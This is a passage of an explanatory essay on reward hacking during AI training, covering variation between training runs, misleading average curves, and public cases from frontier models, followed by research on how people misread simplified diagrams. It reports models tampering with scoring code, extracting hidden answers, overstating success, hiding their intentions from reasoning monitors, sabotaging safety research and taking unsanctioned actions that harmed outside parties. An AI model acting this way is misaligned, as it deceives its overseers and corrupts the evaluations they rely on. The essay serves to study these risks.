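Even runs of the same recipe had different onsets. To measure this variation, Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the four-billion-parameter model. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five, used one group's median onset to predict the other's, and repeated this a hundred times. The average error was 23.5%. Both groups came from the same recipe, so the error reflects only the variation between runs.

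Their simulator, SimHack, had an average error of 11.3%. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack, or neither. At every step it draws some attempts at random and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, since a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fitted these adjustments to ten runs of the smaller model and simulated each recipe for the larger model a hundred times.

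| Recipe | Error using five real runs | Error using SimHack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random order, second version | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Easy problems first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 attempts per problem | 40.3% | 19.3% |
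| 64 attempts per problem | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The zeros in the top row probably mean that hacking never took over at the lower learning rate, because Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for any run without one. Without that recipe, the averages would be 26.9% and 12.9%.

The simulator could beat five real runs of the same recipe because five is a small sample, and a hundred simulated runs give a steadier median if the simulator is roughly right. Its success also suggests that the timing of hacking is partly predictable as a range of likely steps, although a developer still couldn't use that range to predict when a particular run will start hacking.

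Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. So the number of steps a developer can safely train for depends on the order of the problems as well as on the model and the reward, and changing the order may nearly double it.

The onset of hacking is distinct from the peak of the true reward. In most of these runs, an attempt that solved the problem but also weakened the tests counted as a hack. Hacking could therefore pass 50% while many of the programs still worked.

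### Averages that no run follows

Because runs vary, researchers often plot their average, which can change the shape of the curve. If the hacking rate in each of ten runs jumps from 0 to 100% in a single step, the first at step 20, the next at step 30, and so on up to step 110, their average rises steadily. At step 60 the average is 50%, although five of the runs are hacking all the time and the other five aren't hacking at all.

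The same thing can happen to the true reward. Suppose each run honestly solves another 0.5% of the problems with every step, until it switches abruptly to hacking and its honest solutions drop to zero. The table shows the averages for the ten runs.

| Step | Average hacking rate | Average share solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 5% |
| 30 | 20% | 12% |
| 50 | 40% | 15% |
| 60 | 50% | 15% |
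| 80 | 70% | 12% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% |
| 110 | 100% | 0% |

When plotted every ten steps, the averages in the last column form the rounded hump of the teaching diagram, but each individual run climbs in a straight line and then collapses. When the average peaks, between steps 50 and 60, four or five runs have already collapsed and the rest are still improving. A developer with a single run would never see the gentle bend in the average.

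The invented runs vary more than most of the real ones. Predicting the median onset of five invented runs from the other five would give an average error of about 39%, close to the errors for the two most variable recipes in the SimHack study.

According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, the psychologist William Estes warned early on that an average learning curve could come from an unlimited variety of individual curves. The paper gives the example of people who discover a rule suddenly but at different times. The group's average rises gradually because it mixes those who have found the rule with those who haven't.

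Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined the learning curves of individual animals and argued that the smooth curve in textbooks is largely a product of averaging over animals that each improve abruptly. In *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review of the neuroscience of learning, Moore and Kuchibhotla agree that group averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. They add that averaging within one animal can also hide sudden improvement, because a single score for a whole training session conceals a jump partway through it. Smoothing a plot of reward hacking over many training steps can also hide an abrupt change.

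Not every individual curve is a step, however. The psychologist Justin Harris followed Gallistel and colleagues' suggestion and fitted a separate curve to each rat's responses. Many rats started responding late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. A smooth average can come from either abrupt or smooth individual curves, so you have to look at the individual curves to know which they are.

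Language models provide a closer parallel. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained from ten random starting points. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at times that varied from run to run. These abilities were not reward hacks, but a model also has to learn a successful hack, so hacks could plausibly appear in the same way.

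Too few runs can have the opposite effect, making a gradual change look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differ only in their random seed tend either to succeed at a task or to fail at it. The chance of success rises gradually with model size, but the most common outcome switches suddenly from failure to success. A plot based on one or a few runs per size will usually show the most common outcome, so the change will look like a sudden jump. If only a few agents represent each network size in the traffic and COVID simulators, the phase transitions there may look sharper than they are for the same reason.

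Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend lining up individual curves at the point where each animal reaches a set standard of performance before averaging them. Researchers could similarly line up training runs at the point where hacking begins. For the ten invented runs, this would recover the sudden jump. With noisy data, however, a run often crosses a threshold on a random upward blip, so lining runs up this way can make a gradual change look more abrupt than it was. Plotting every run as a thin line behind the average would avoid both problems, and is simple enough for a lecture slide.

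This also matters for the earlier evidence, because the smooth gold-reward curves average over many prompts and the single-peaked coding curve averages over runs. Even a formula that closely fits an average doesn't show how individual prompts or runs behave. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) derives a smooth curve that explains at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models. It also points out that a reward curve alone can't distinguish reward hacking from several other failures.

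Training runs do sometimes agree with each other. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers accepted by the automatic checker rose from 69.5% to 99.4% over training, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same changes. But 56.2% of the accepted answers were already hacks when this training began, so the results couldn't depend much on when each run happened to find its first hack.

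### Small models and planted loopholes

Most of these coding runs used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model, with four or five runs per condition to account for variation between runs. Repeating runs at that size is expensive, which probably explains why the largest collection of runs used some of the smallest models.

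The researchers also deliberately made the tasks easy to exploit. Wu and Tang say that their setup isn't meant to represent how production systems are configured, and that denying a model permission to change its tests is generally simpler than the defense they propose. Beigi and colleagues likewise used a small set of known loopholes. Planting a loophole lets researchers count hacks reliably, but it probably affects how soon hacking appears. The fact that a model can find a planted loophole within 25 steps is weak evidence of how long it would take to find an obscure one in a complicated environment, or whether it ever would.

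Pass-or-fail rewards may also make hacking look more sudden than it would under graded rewards. In the LeetCode runs, a program that nearly works earns no more than one that fails every test, while a successful hack earns the full reward, often by a method that works on every problem. A chatbot that pads its answers can gain a little reward from each extra sentence. Padding could plausibly increase gradually while coding hacks take over within a few dozen steps, but none of these studies compares the two directly.

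*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting rates from different setups alongside the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as a hack, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. It draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from comparisons between models, because those models also differ in training, prompting and tasks. The same caution applies to onset times. A typical onset of 60 steps describes one model, one set of problems and one loophole, so another developer couldn't use it as a safe limit.

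## Evidence from frontier and deployed models

Developers of the largest AI systems can't draw the lower line of the teaching diagram. No set of tests covers everything people ask a chatbot, and there may be no stronger model to act as a judge. Developers have to rely on evaluation scores, user ratings, logs, complaints and staff impressions. Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking in such models rarely looks like total collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. The first sign of trouble may be a conflict between two of the developers' sources of evidence.

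### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

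OpenAI's account gives no weights for these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how two changes that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. Suppose the primary signal scores a plain answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.8. The flattering answer gets the higher total once feedback has more than 40% of the weight. If feedback starts at 10% and two changes each add 20 percentage points, either change alone leaves the plain answer ahead, 0.71 to 0.66, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.65.

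Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

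The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they relied partly on the same kind of evidence. Their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Anthropic's split-data experiment had a similar weakness.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

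Lambert opens a lecture on overoptimization with this case, and it illustrates how a model can improve on its training signals while getting worse for users. But OpenAI's account compares two released versions of the model, and a hump, a steady decline or a sudden drop could all pass through those two points. OpenAI blames a changed mix of rewards and doesn't suggest that it trained for too long on the old one, so stopping earlier might not have solved the problem.

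The testers' unease was a warning, but it was easy to overrule. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

A more recent case at OpenAI did much less harm. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins oddly often. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained on that reward mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models. The flaw therefore carried over into later training runs, which a diagram of one run cannot show.

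### Rates of cheating on tests

Tests of coding and research agents have measured how often reward hacking occurs. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested early versions of OpenAI's o3 in 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, METR detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts. The rate was much higher on a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by changing the timing code so that it recorded an implausibly short run.

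Those five runs are 21% of the total, but with only 24 runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 40%. The 1% average also doesn't show how concentrated the hacking was, so someone who knew only the average would have expected far less hacking on this task.

Rogero collects several rates from 2026, which the table shows beside the results for o3.

| Model | Setting | What the evaluators counted | Rate |
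|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All METR tasks | Attempted reward hacking | About 1% of attempts |
| o3 | One chip-programming task | Successful tampering with the score | 5 of 24 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | Attempted reward hacking | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Retrieving a known solution | 63% of successful solutions |
| Coding agents in ordinary use | Transcripts of user sessions | Severe cases of overstating success or evading monitoring | Nearly 2% |

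These figures measure different things, so they don't show that hacking rose from 1% to 80% in a year. MirrorCode asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and some of its tasks would take a person weeks. The SWE-bench Pro figure is a share of successes, so it can't be compared with a share of attempts. It also depends on the accuracy of another AI model, which the software company Cursor used to review 731 runs. The figure for ordinary use, from the research group Transluce, covers only flagrant or highly consequential cases.

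Comparing models on the same tasks with the same software is more informative. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with that setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR gives no percentage and cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card, according to R&D World.

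The cheating made it hard to tell how capable the model was. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
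| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The teaching diagram shows true reward with a definite height at every point, but here the evaluators couldn't settle on one number even with the full results.

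### Capability and the difficulty of the test

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero's survey, Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed a similar trend, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less.

Test difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Rogero cites work by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. This fits the controlled coding studies, where hacking spread when honest solutions were scarce.

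Suppose every model cheats on 60% of the problems it can't solve and 5% of those it can. A weak model that can solve 20% of a test cheats on 49% of it. A stronger model that can solve 90% cheats on 10.5%. If the evaluators then switch to a harder test, where the stronger model can solve 20%, its rate returns to 49%. A chart of these results would show cheating fall and then rise, although the models' tendency to cheat never changed.

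### Why case reports don't give a curve

The reports are good evidence that reward hacking occurs in frontier models from more than one developer, including in ordinary use. But most public reports describe a finished model or a single incident. To find the shape of a curve, researchers would need to measure the same model on the same tasks at many points in training, with a reliable way to separate honest success from cheating.

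According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave versions of o3 information about what users and developers wanted and what the grading system rewarded, then tested what the model did when these conflicted. The model increasingly favored what the grading system rewarded as training progressed. This is direct evidence of a trend during a frontier model's training. But the study measured which of these the model followed, so it can't show whether the quality of the model's work rose, fell or did both.

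A case at OpenAI resembles that of the small coding models, which stopped hacking for a while and then resumed. Models in training exploited an internal management system for over two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system to communicate. Rogero presents this as an example of training that reinforced the search for exploits. The case shows that such behavior can return after a fix, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

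Published cases are also a selective sample. MIRI has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, and Rogero had less reason to discuss uneventful runs in a survey of hacking examples. Companies have some control over what outsiders learn, too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information, and could redact or anonymize it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

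Even with full access, evaluators can count only the cheating they detect. Rogero describes research in which developers made a monitor of the models' written reasoning part of the training reward. The models could learn to hide their intentions from the monitor and keep hacking. A graph of detected hacking would then show a decline even if the models were hacking as much as before.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehavior, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A lower observed rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer achieved it.

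### Harm outside the original task

The diagram's vertical axis suggests that the worst result of reward hacking is poor work on the task at hand. Anthropic's November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues is important evidence against this belief. They examined how else models changed when they learned to hack rewards in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for released models. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased other misbehavior, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research.

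Further training with human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation might have concluded that the misbehavior was gone. Showing this result on the diagram would require at least two lines for true reward, one for casual chats and one for complex tasks.

How the researchers described hacking to the model also mattered. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can still exploit flaws in the reward, which helps developers find them, but it does so without defying its instructions. The method reduced the wider misbehavior. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in its protection. Rogero adds that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defense among several.

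One plausible explanation is that a model trained to hack against its instructions learns to ignore what people want more generally, while a model permitted to hack learns a narrower habit. Whatever the explanation, two models that earn the same proxy reward with the same exploit would sit at the same point on the teaching diagram, even though they could behave very differently in other situations.

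Some incidents have affected people outside the company that ran the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a security test. That is the same rate at which o3 tampered with the timing code, but the consequences were much more serious. Readers can therefore learn little about harm from a rate of hacking without a description of what the model did.

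### Christiano's warning and METR's review

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board two months earlier (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). According to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*), Christiano warned the audience of "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029. The reasoning Field reports is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

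*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as when AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people cannot stop them. Christiano put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" over three years if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

Three weeks earlier, METR had published a more reassuring judgment about existing models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

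METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic checked the draft.

The two judgments are compatible because they concern different periods. METR assessed models that existed in July, while Christiano was mostly talking about future models. They also agree that if limited capability is the main reason current models are safe, more capable models with the same habits would be more dangerous.

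Still, gaming a test is far from taking over. A model that steals an answer key has shown that it will break rules to get a higher score. To take over, it would also need to seek lasting power and be able to resist attempts to stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It also judged that agents in early 2026 couldn't have kept a sizable unauthorized operation hidden from an active investigation. Christiano's coin flip is a personal forecast about how these limits will change, and the cheating rates measured so far can't confirm or refute it.

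Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its own assessment, the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In that case, developers could not count on seeing the risk grow and stopping in time, as they could if it followed a smooth curve.

Capabilities have already improved since July. METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers software can check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A low risk estimate that depends on limited capability has to be checked again for each stronger model.

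## How people read simplified diagrams

A misleading diagram does little harm if viewers don't take it literally. Psychologists and education researchers have run many experiments on how people read diagrams and graphs, though apparently none on the single-curve diagram. Their results suggest which of the six beliefs a viewer is likely to form, but the experiments used material such as storm maps and ladybug diagrams, so applying the results to reward hacking is always an inference.

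### When a picture helps

*Connecting spatial thinking to STEM learning through visualizations* (Taylor, Burte and Renshaw, 2023) reports that STEM textbooks contain from one to more than two visuals per page, and that people learn better from text and pictures together than from either alone. Readers have to pick out the relevant parts of a picture, organize them in memory and connect them with what they already know. Unfamiliar pictures take more effort, and conventions differ between fields. Physicists and chemists, for example, give opposite signs to the work done in a system, so a line that slopes up on one field's graph may slope down on the other's.

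*Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations* (Menendez, 2026) describes a typical experiment in which undergraduates learned about pulleys from text alone or from text with a picture. Those who had the picture remembered and understood more, both immediately and two weeks later. But a picture also adds information, and few studies compare it with the same information in words, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the picture itself.

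The benefit depends partly on what the picture emphasizes. In another experiment in the review, people used weather maps to work out wind direction, which depends on air pressure. They were more accurate when the map made pressure stand out than when it made temperature stand out.

Menendez concludes that leaving out irrelevant details can improve learning. A detail is relevant if the learner needs it to understand the lesson, if it applies beyond the example, or if a later test will cover it. Relevance therefore depends on the lesson. If a lecturer only wants to show that a proxy can diverge from its goal, the variation between training runs is probably irrelevant. But students need to see that variation in a lecture about when to stop training, and the usual drawing omits it.

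Carifio and Perla (2009), in *A Critique of the Theoretical and Empirical Literature*, call the research on visual aids fragmented and say that uncontrolled variables have masked some effects. Menendez's review is also limited because it concentrates on pictures of objects and schematic drawings, such as circuit diagrams, and treats graphs as a separate category. The single-curve diagram looks like a graph but usually contains no data, so experiments on graphs and on these other pictures are both relevant.

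### Lines suggest trends

Zacks and Tversky (1999), in *Bars and Lines*, gave 69 Stanford undergraduates a graph of two data points, drawn either as two bars or as a line joining the points. Each student described the graph in a sentence. Everyone who saw a line described a trend, such as Y increasing as X increases. All but five of those who saw bars compared two separate amounts. With only two points, the two kinds of description are logically equivalent.

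The first graphs had no subject matter, so Zacks and Tversky repeated the test with 106 students and graphs of height. Half the versions compared females with males, and half compared 10-year-olds with 12-year-olds. The odds of describing a trend (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 15 times as high for lines as for bars, but only seven times as high for ages as for sexes. Three of the 25 students who saw a line joining the two sexes described a trend, including one who wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is".

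In a third experiment, 99 students drew a graph from a written description. Those who read that height "increases" from one group to the other tended to draw a line, while those who read that it was greater in one group tended to draw bars. Few of the students in the first two experiments had taken a statistics course, so they were probably not following a rule they had learned in class.

If people read the single-curve diagram in the same way, they will probably describe its left half as "quality improves as optimization increases". That rule has no exceptions, so it amounts to believing that early optimization always helps. This is an inference, but a fairly small one, because the diagram does show a rising line there.

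A line also encourages people to imagine one thing changing. When it connects results from separately trained models, as in the traffic and summarization studies, viewers may picture a single system moving along the curve. This presumably supports the belief that the horizontal axis represents a single adjustable setting. Reading the line as a trend is sometimes right, though, as it is for the medical and science runs with two judges.

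An experiment by Alibali and Booth bears more directly on whether people see a change as gradual or sudden, which Zacks and Tversky didn't ask. As Menendez describes it, college students solved word problems about continuous change, with pictures that showed the change either in steps or smoothly. Students were more likely to use methods that treated the change as a series of steps if their picture showed steps, and as continuous if it showed a smooth change.

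The picture affected how students reasoned, not only how they described it. A smooth hump would probably also lead students to reason about reward hacking as a gradual decline that gives warning. This belief has some of the most direct support of the six, but it is still an inference from mathematics problems to machine learning. In a later experiment with the same type of problem, continuous or discrete wording had a similar effect. A lecturer who draws a smooth hump while talking about sudden collapse is therefore giving students conflicting cues, and these experiments don't show which would influence them more.

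### One shape for many outcomes

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map that shows the probable path of a storm's center as a cone. The center has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside the cone. The cone widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead, and it does not show the size of the storm.

In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) tested how people read the hurricane forecast cone. They analyzed responses from 179 students at the University of Utah, very few of whom had experienced a hurricane. Some saw the cone and others saw an ensemble, a set of lines each showing one possible path. After judging the storm's size or strength at various places, the students answered questions about what the display meant.

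| Statement | Agreed after seeing the cone | Agreed after seeing separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the hurricane getting larger | 70% | 39% |
| The display shows forecasters becoming less certain of the path | 39% | 53% |

The first difference is moderately large (standardized effect size 0.66) and the second is small (0.29). Even with separate paths, nearly half the students didn't recognize that the display showed growing uncertainty.

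The cone also affected the students' estimates of the storm's size and wind strength. They chose its future size from a row of nine circles, each 30% larger than the one before. At the center of the forecast, those who saw the cone chose a circle about 0.7 steps larger, on average, than those who saw separate paths, which corresponds to a storm about 20% wider. They also expected stronger winds.

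The single-curve diagram has nothing like the cone to show how runs vary. Many students missed the uncertainty even in a display designed to show it, so viewers of a single curve are unlikely to infer it on their own. This suggests that the missing spread makes two of the six beliefs more likely: that every run follows the same curve, and that stopping in time is safe. Shading a band around the true line might not fix this. Some viewers could take a widening band to mean that quality swings more wildly late in training, just as students took the widening cone to mean that the storm was growing.

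Researchers also have to choose which kind of variation to plot. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely they know an average, while a 95% prediction interval shows how much individual outcomes vary. In an experiment reported in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), people overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it when they saw confidence intervals instead of prediction intervals.

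The confidence interval for an average can be much narrower than the range of individual results. Suppose 25 training runs end with an average true reward of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The confidence interval for the average is about 44 to 56, but individual runs could easily end anywhere from 20 to 80. Adding more runs would narrow the confidence interval almost to a line without making any single run more predictable. A reader who confused the two would think that nearly every run ends close to 50, so a narrow band around a well-measured average could encourage belief in a universal curve as much as a sketch does.

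Plotting every run as a thin line would show the variation directly, but individual lines can mislead people too. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students a set of storm paths and two oil rigs, one closer to the middle of the forecast, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The students picked the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when it lay on one of the paths, but in only 12 of 688 when the closer rig did.

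The paths are only a sample of what the storm might do, so a path that happens to cross a rig means very little. The effect persisted when 35 other students could also answer "equal damage". When those answers are excluded, the students picked the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when it was on a path and in 1 of 481 when it wasn't. A student who sees ten training runs as ten lines might similarly think that hacking can begin only where one of the lines drops.

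An animated plot can also show variation as movement, by displaying one possible outcome at a time. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, compared such animations with error bars and static sets of lines, and found that the animations helped untrained people judge which way ambiguous data were heading. A lecturer could show several training runs in turn, although nobody in these studies was judging a curve with a peak.

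### What a short lesson leaves behind

Students may see the single-curve diagram for only a minute or two. Menendez, Sabbagh and colleagues (2023), in *Timelines or time cycles*, tested whether such brief exposure has any effect. They showed undergraduates a 90-second video about the ladybug's life cycle, with the stages arranged in a circle for some and in a line for others. The two versions were otherwise identical.

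In the first study, about half of the 161 students drew a circular life cycle before the lesson. Afterward, those who had seen the circle were more likely to draw one, and those who had seen the line were less likely to. In the second study, with 195 students, the effect carried over to butterflies, which the lesson hadn't covered, and lasted until another drawing task at the end of the session.

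The students' preferences changed too. The researchers showed them pairs of life-cycle diagrams and asked which was better. The table shows how often they chose the circular version over the linear one.

| Study | Diagram in the lesson | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | Not measured | 53.0% |
| First | Circular | Not measured | 77.2% |
| Second | Linear | 62.1% | 61.2% |
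| Second | Circular | 58.0% | 70.7% |

In the second study, the circular lesson raised the preference for circles by about 13 percentage points, while the linear lesson hardly changed it. Menendez and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.5 for the first study, but the ratio calculated from the percentages in the table is only about 3.0. Their figure is larger because their statistical model estimates the effect on an individual student, and students differed widely in how strongly they favored one layout. The percentages better show how much a class would change.

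By analogy, someone who has seen the single-curve diagram will probably draw one hump when asked to sketch reward hacking, and will think a picture with one hump looks right. This makes the belief in exactly one turning point more likely, but the inference is weaker than the one about gradual change, because drawing habits aren't the same as beliefs. In the first study, the diagram's layout changed what students drew but had no measurable effect on what they learned about metamorphosis. The researchers suspect that the effect on drawing fades quickly. But a student of AI alignment may see the same hump in a textbook, a lecture and several websites, and repeated exposure could strengthen the habit.

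The studies also tested how students interpret a lack of detail. Students saw a colorful, detailed life-cycle diagram and a plain one, and were asked whether each showed the life cycle of a ladybug or of an insect. Either answer is correct, since ladybugs are insects. Students mostly chose "ladybug", but they were more likely to choose "insect" for the plain diagram. In an earlier experiment, adults who learned from a plain diagram also applied the lesson to a wider range of animals. Menendez and colleagues argue that people use the amount of detail to judge how widely a picture applies.

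The single-curve diagram is very plain, usually with no numbers on its axes and no named model or task. If people read it as they read the plain ladybug, they will take it to describe reward hacking in general instead of one experiment with one kind of reward model. This is also an inference, but it is another reason to expect people to believe that every run follows the same curve. Error bars wouldn't fix this, but a caption naming the model and task might help.

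### Conventions that nobody explains

Chemistry students learn to draw energy diagrams in which horizontal lines represent orbitals and arrows represent electrons. An arrow points up or down to show the electron's spin, a magnetic property that involves no literal spinning. Dorris and Rau (2022) interviewed 121 undergraduates who had never studied these diagrams to find out how they interpreted the arrows (*Conceptual Challenges Exhibited by Naïve Undergraduate Students*). The students first worked through eight computer-based problems, which explained that the arrows stood for electrons and their direction for spin. The interviewers then asked what the arrows meant, with the diagram out of sight.

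According to the paper's table of results, 76 students (63%) wrongly described electrons as moving in some regular pattern. Many described electrons circling the nucleus or turning on an axis. The word "spin" could easily have caused this, and nearly all the students had taken high school chemistry, so they may already have had the idea. Dorris and Rau say they can't conclude that the materials caused the errors.

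Two less common errors look more like effects of the drawing. Eleven students (9%) thought that electrons moved toward or away from the nucleus. In these diagrams, higher orbitals are roughly those farther from the nucleus, so an up arrow does point away from it. Another 33 students (27%) thought that spin-up and spin-down electrons have different energies or made remarks that implied it. In the textbooks the researchers reviewed, the up arrow always came first. Nothing in chemistry requires this order, but students may have concluded that it meant something.

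Students have similar trouble with other chemistry diagrams. A reaction coordinate diagram plots energy against the progress of a reaction. It is typically a smooth curve with one or more peaks and no numbers along the bottom, so it looks a lot like the teaching picture of reward hacking. *Organic chemistry students' challenges with coherence formation* reports interviews with 36 students in a second organic chemistry course, some of whom misunderstood what features of these diagrams meant. Practice with a notation doesn't guarantee understanding. *Making sense of the arrow-pushing formalism among chemistry majors* found that students used the curved arrows of organic chemistry in a "meaningless, mechanical manner".

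In UW–Madison's *New study identifies problems with diagrams commonly used by chemistry teachers*, Rau says that neither textbook captions nor most instructors explain what the different arrows mean. Teachers may not notice the omission, because the meaning is obvious to them.

The single-curve diagram also has unexplained conventions. Its two lines look equally solid, although an experienced researcher knows that developers usually can't see the lower one. A newcomer could reasonably assume that the developer watches both lines and stops when the lower one turns down. If so, the drawing encourages the beliefs that developers will see a decline begin and that stopping in time is safe. Newcomers may also take the vertical drop for all the damage, much as some chemistry students took an arrow's direction for an electron's. That would support the belief that the only harm is lower quality on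 the same task. Both steps are inferences, and the second is more speculative.

A teacher who knows what to see in a graph may find it hard to imagine not seeing it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. In one demonstration, people who tapped the rhythms of familiar songs on a desk expected listeners to recognize about half of them, but the listeners recognized only about 3%.

Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri (2019), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*, looked for the same effect in graphs. Students at Northwestern University read a story about political parties that drew attention to certain features of a graph of opinion polls. The researchers then told them to ignore the story and predict which features would stand out to people who hadn't read it. They scored each prediction from 5, for the feature a student ranked first, down to 0, for a feature the student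 didn't mention.

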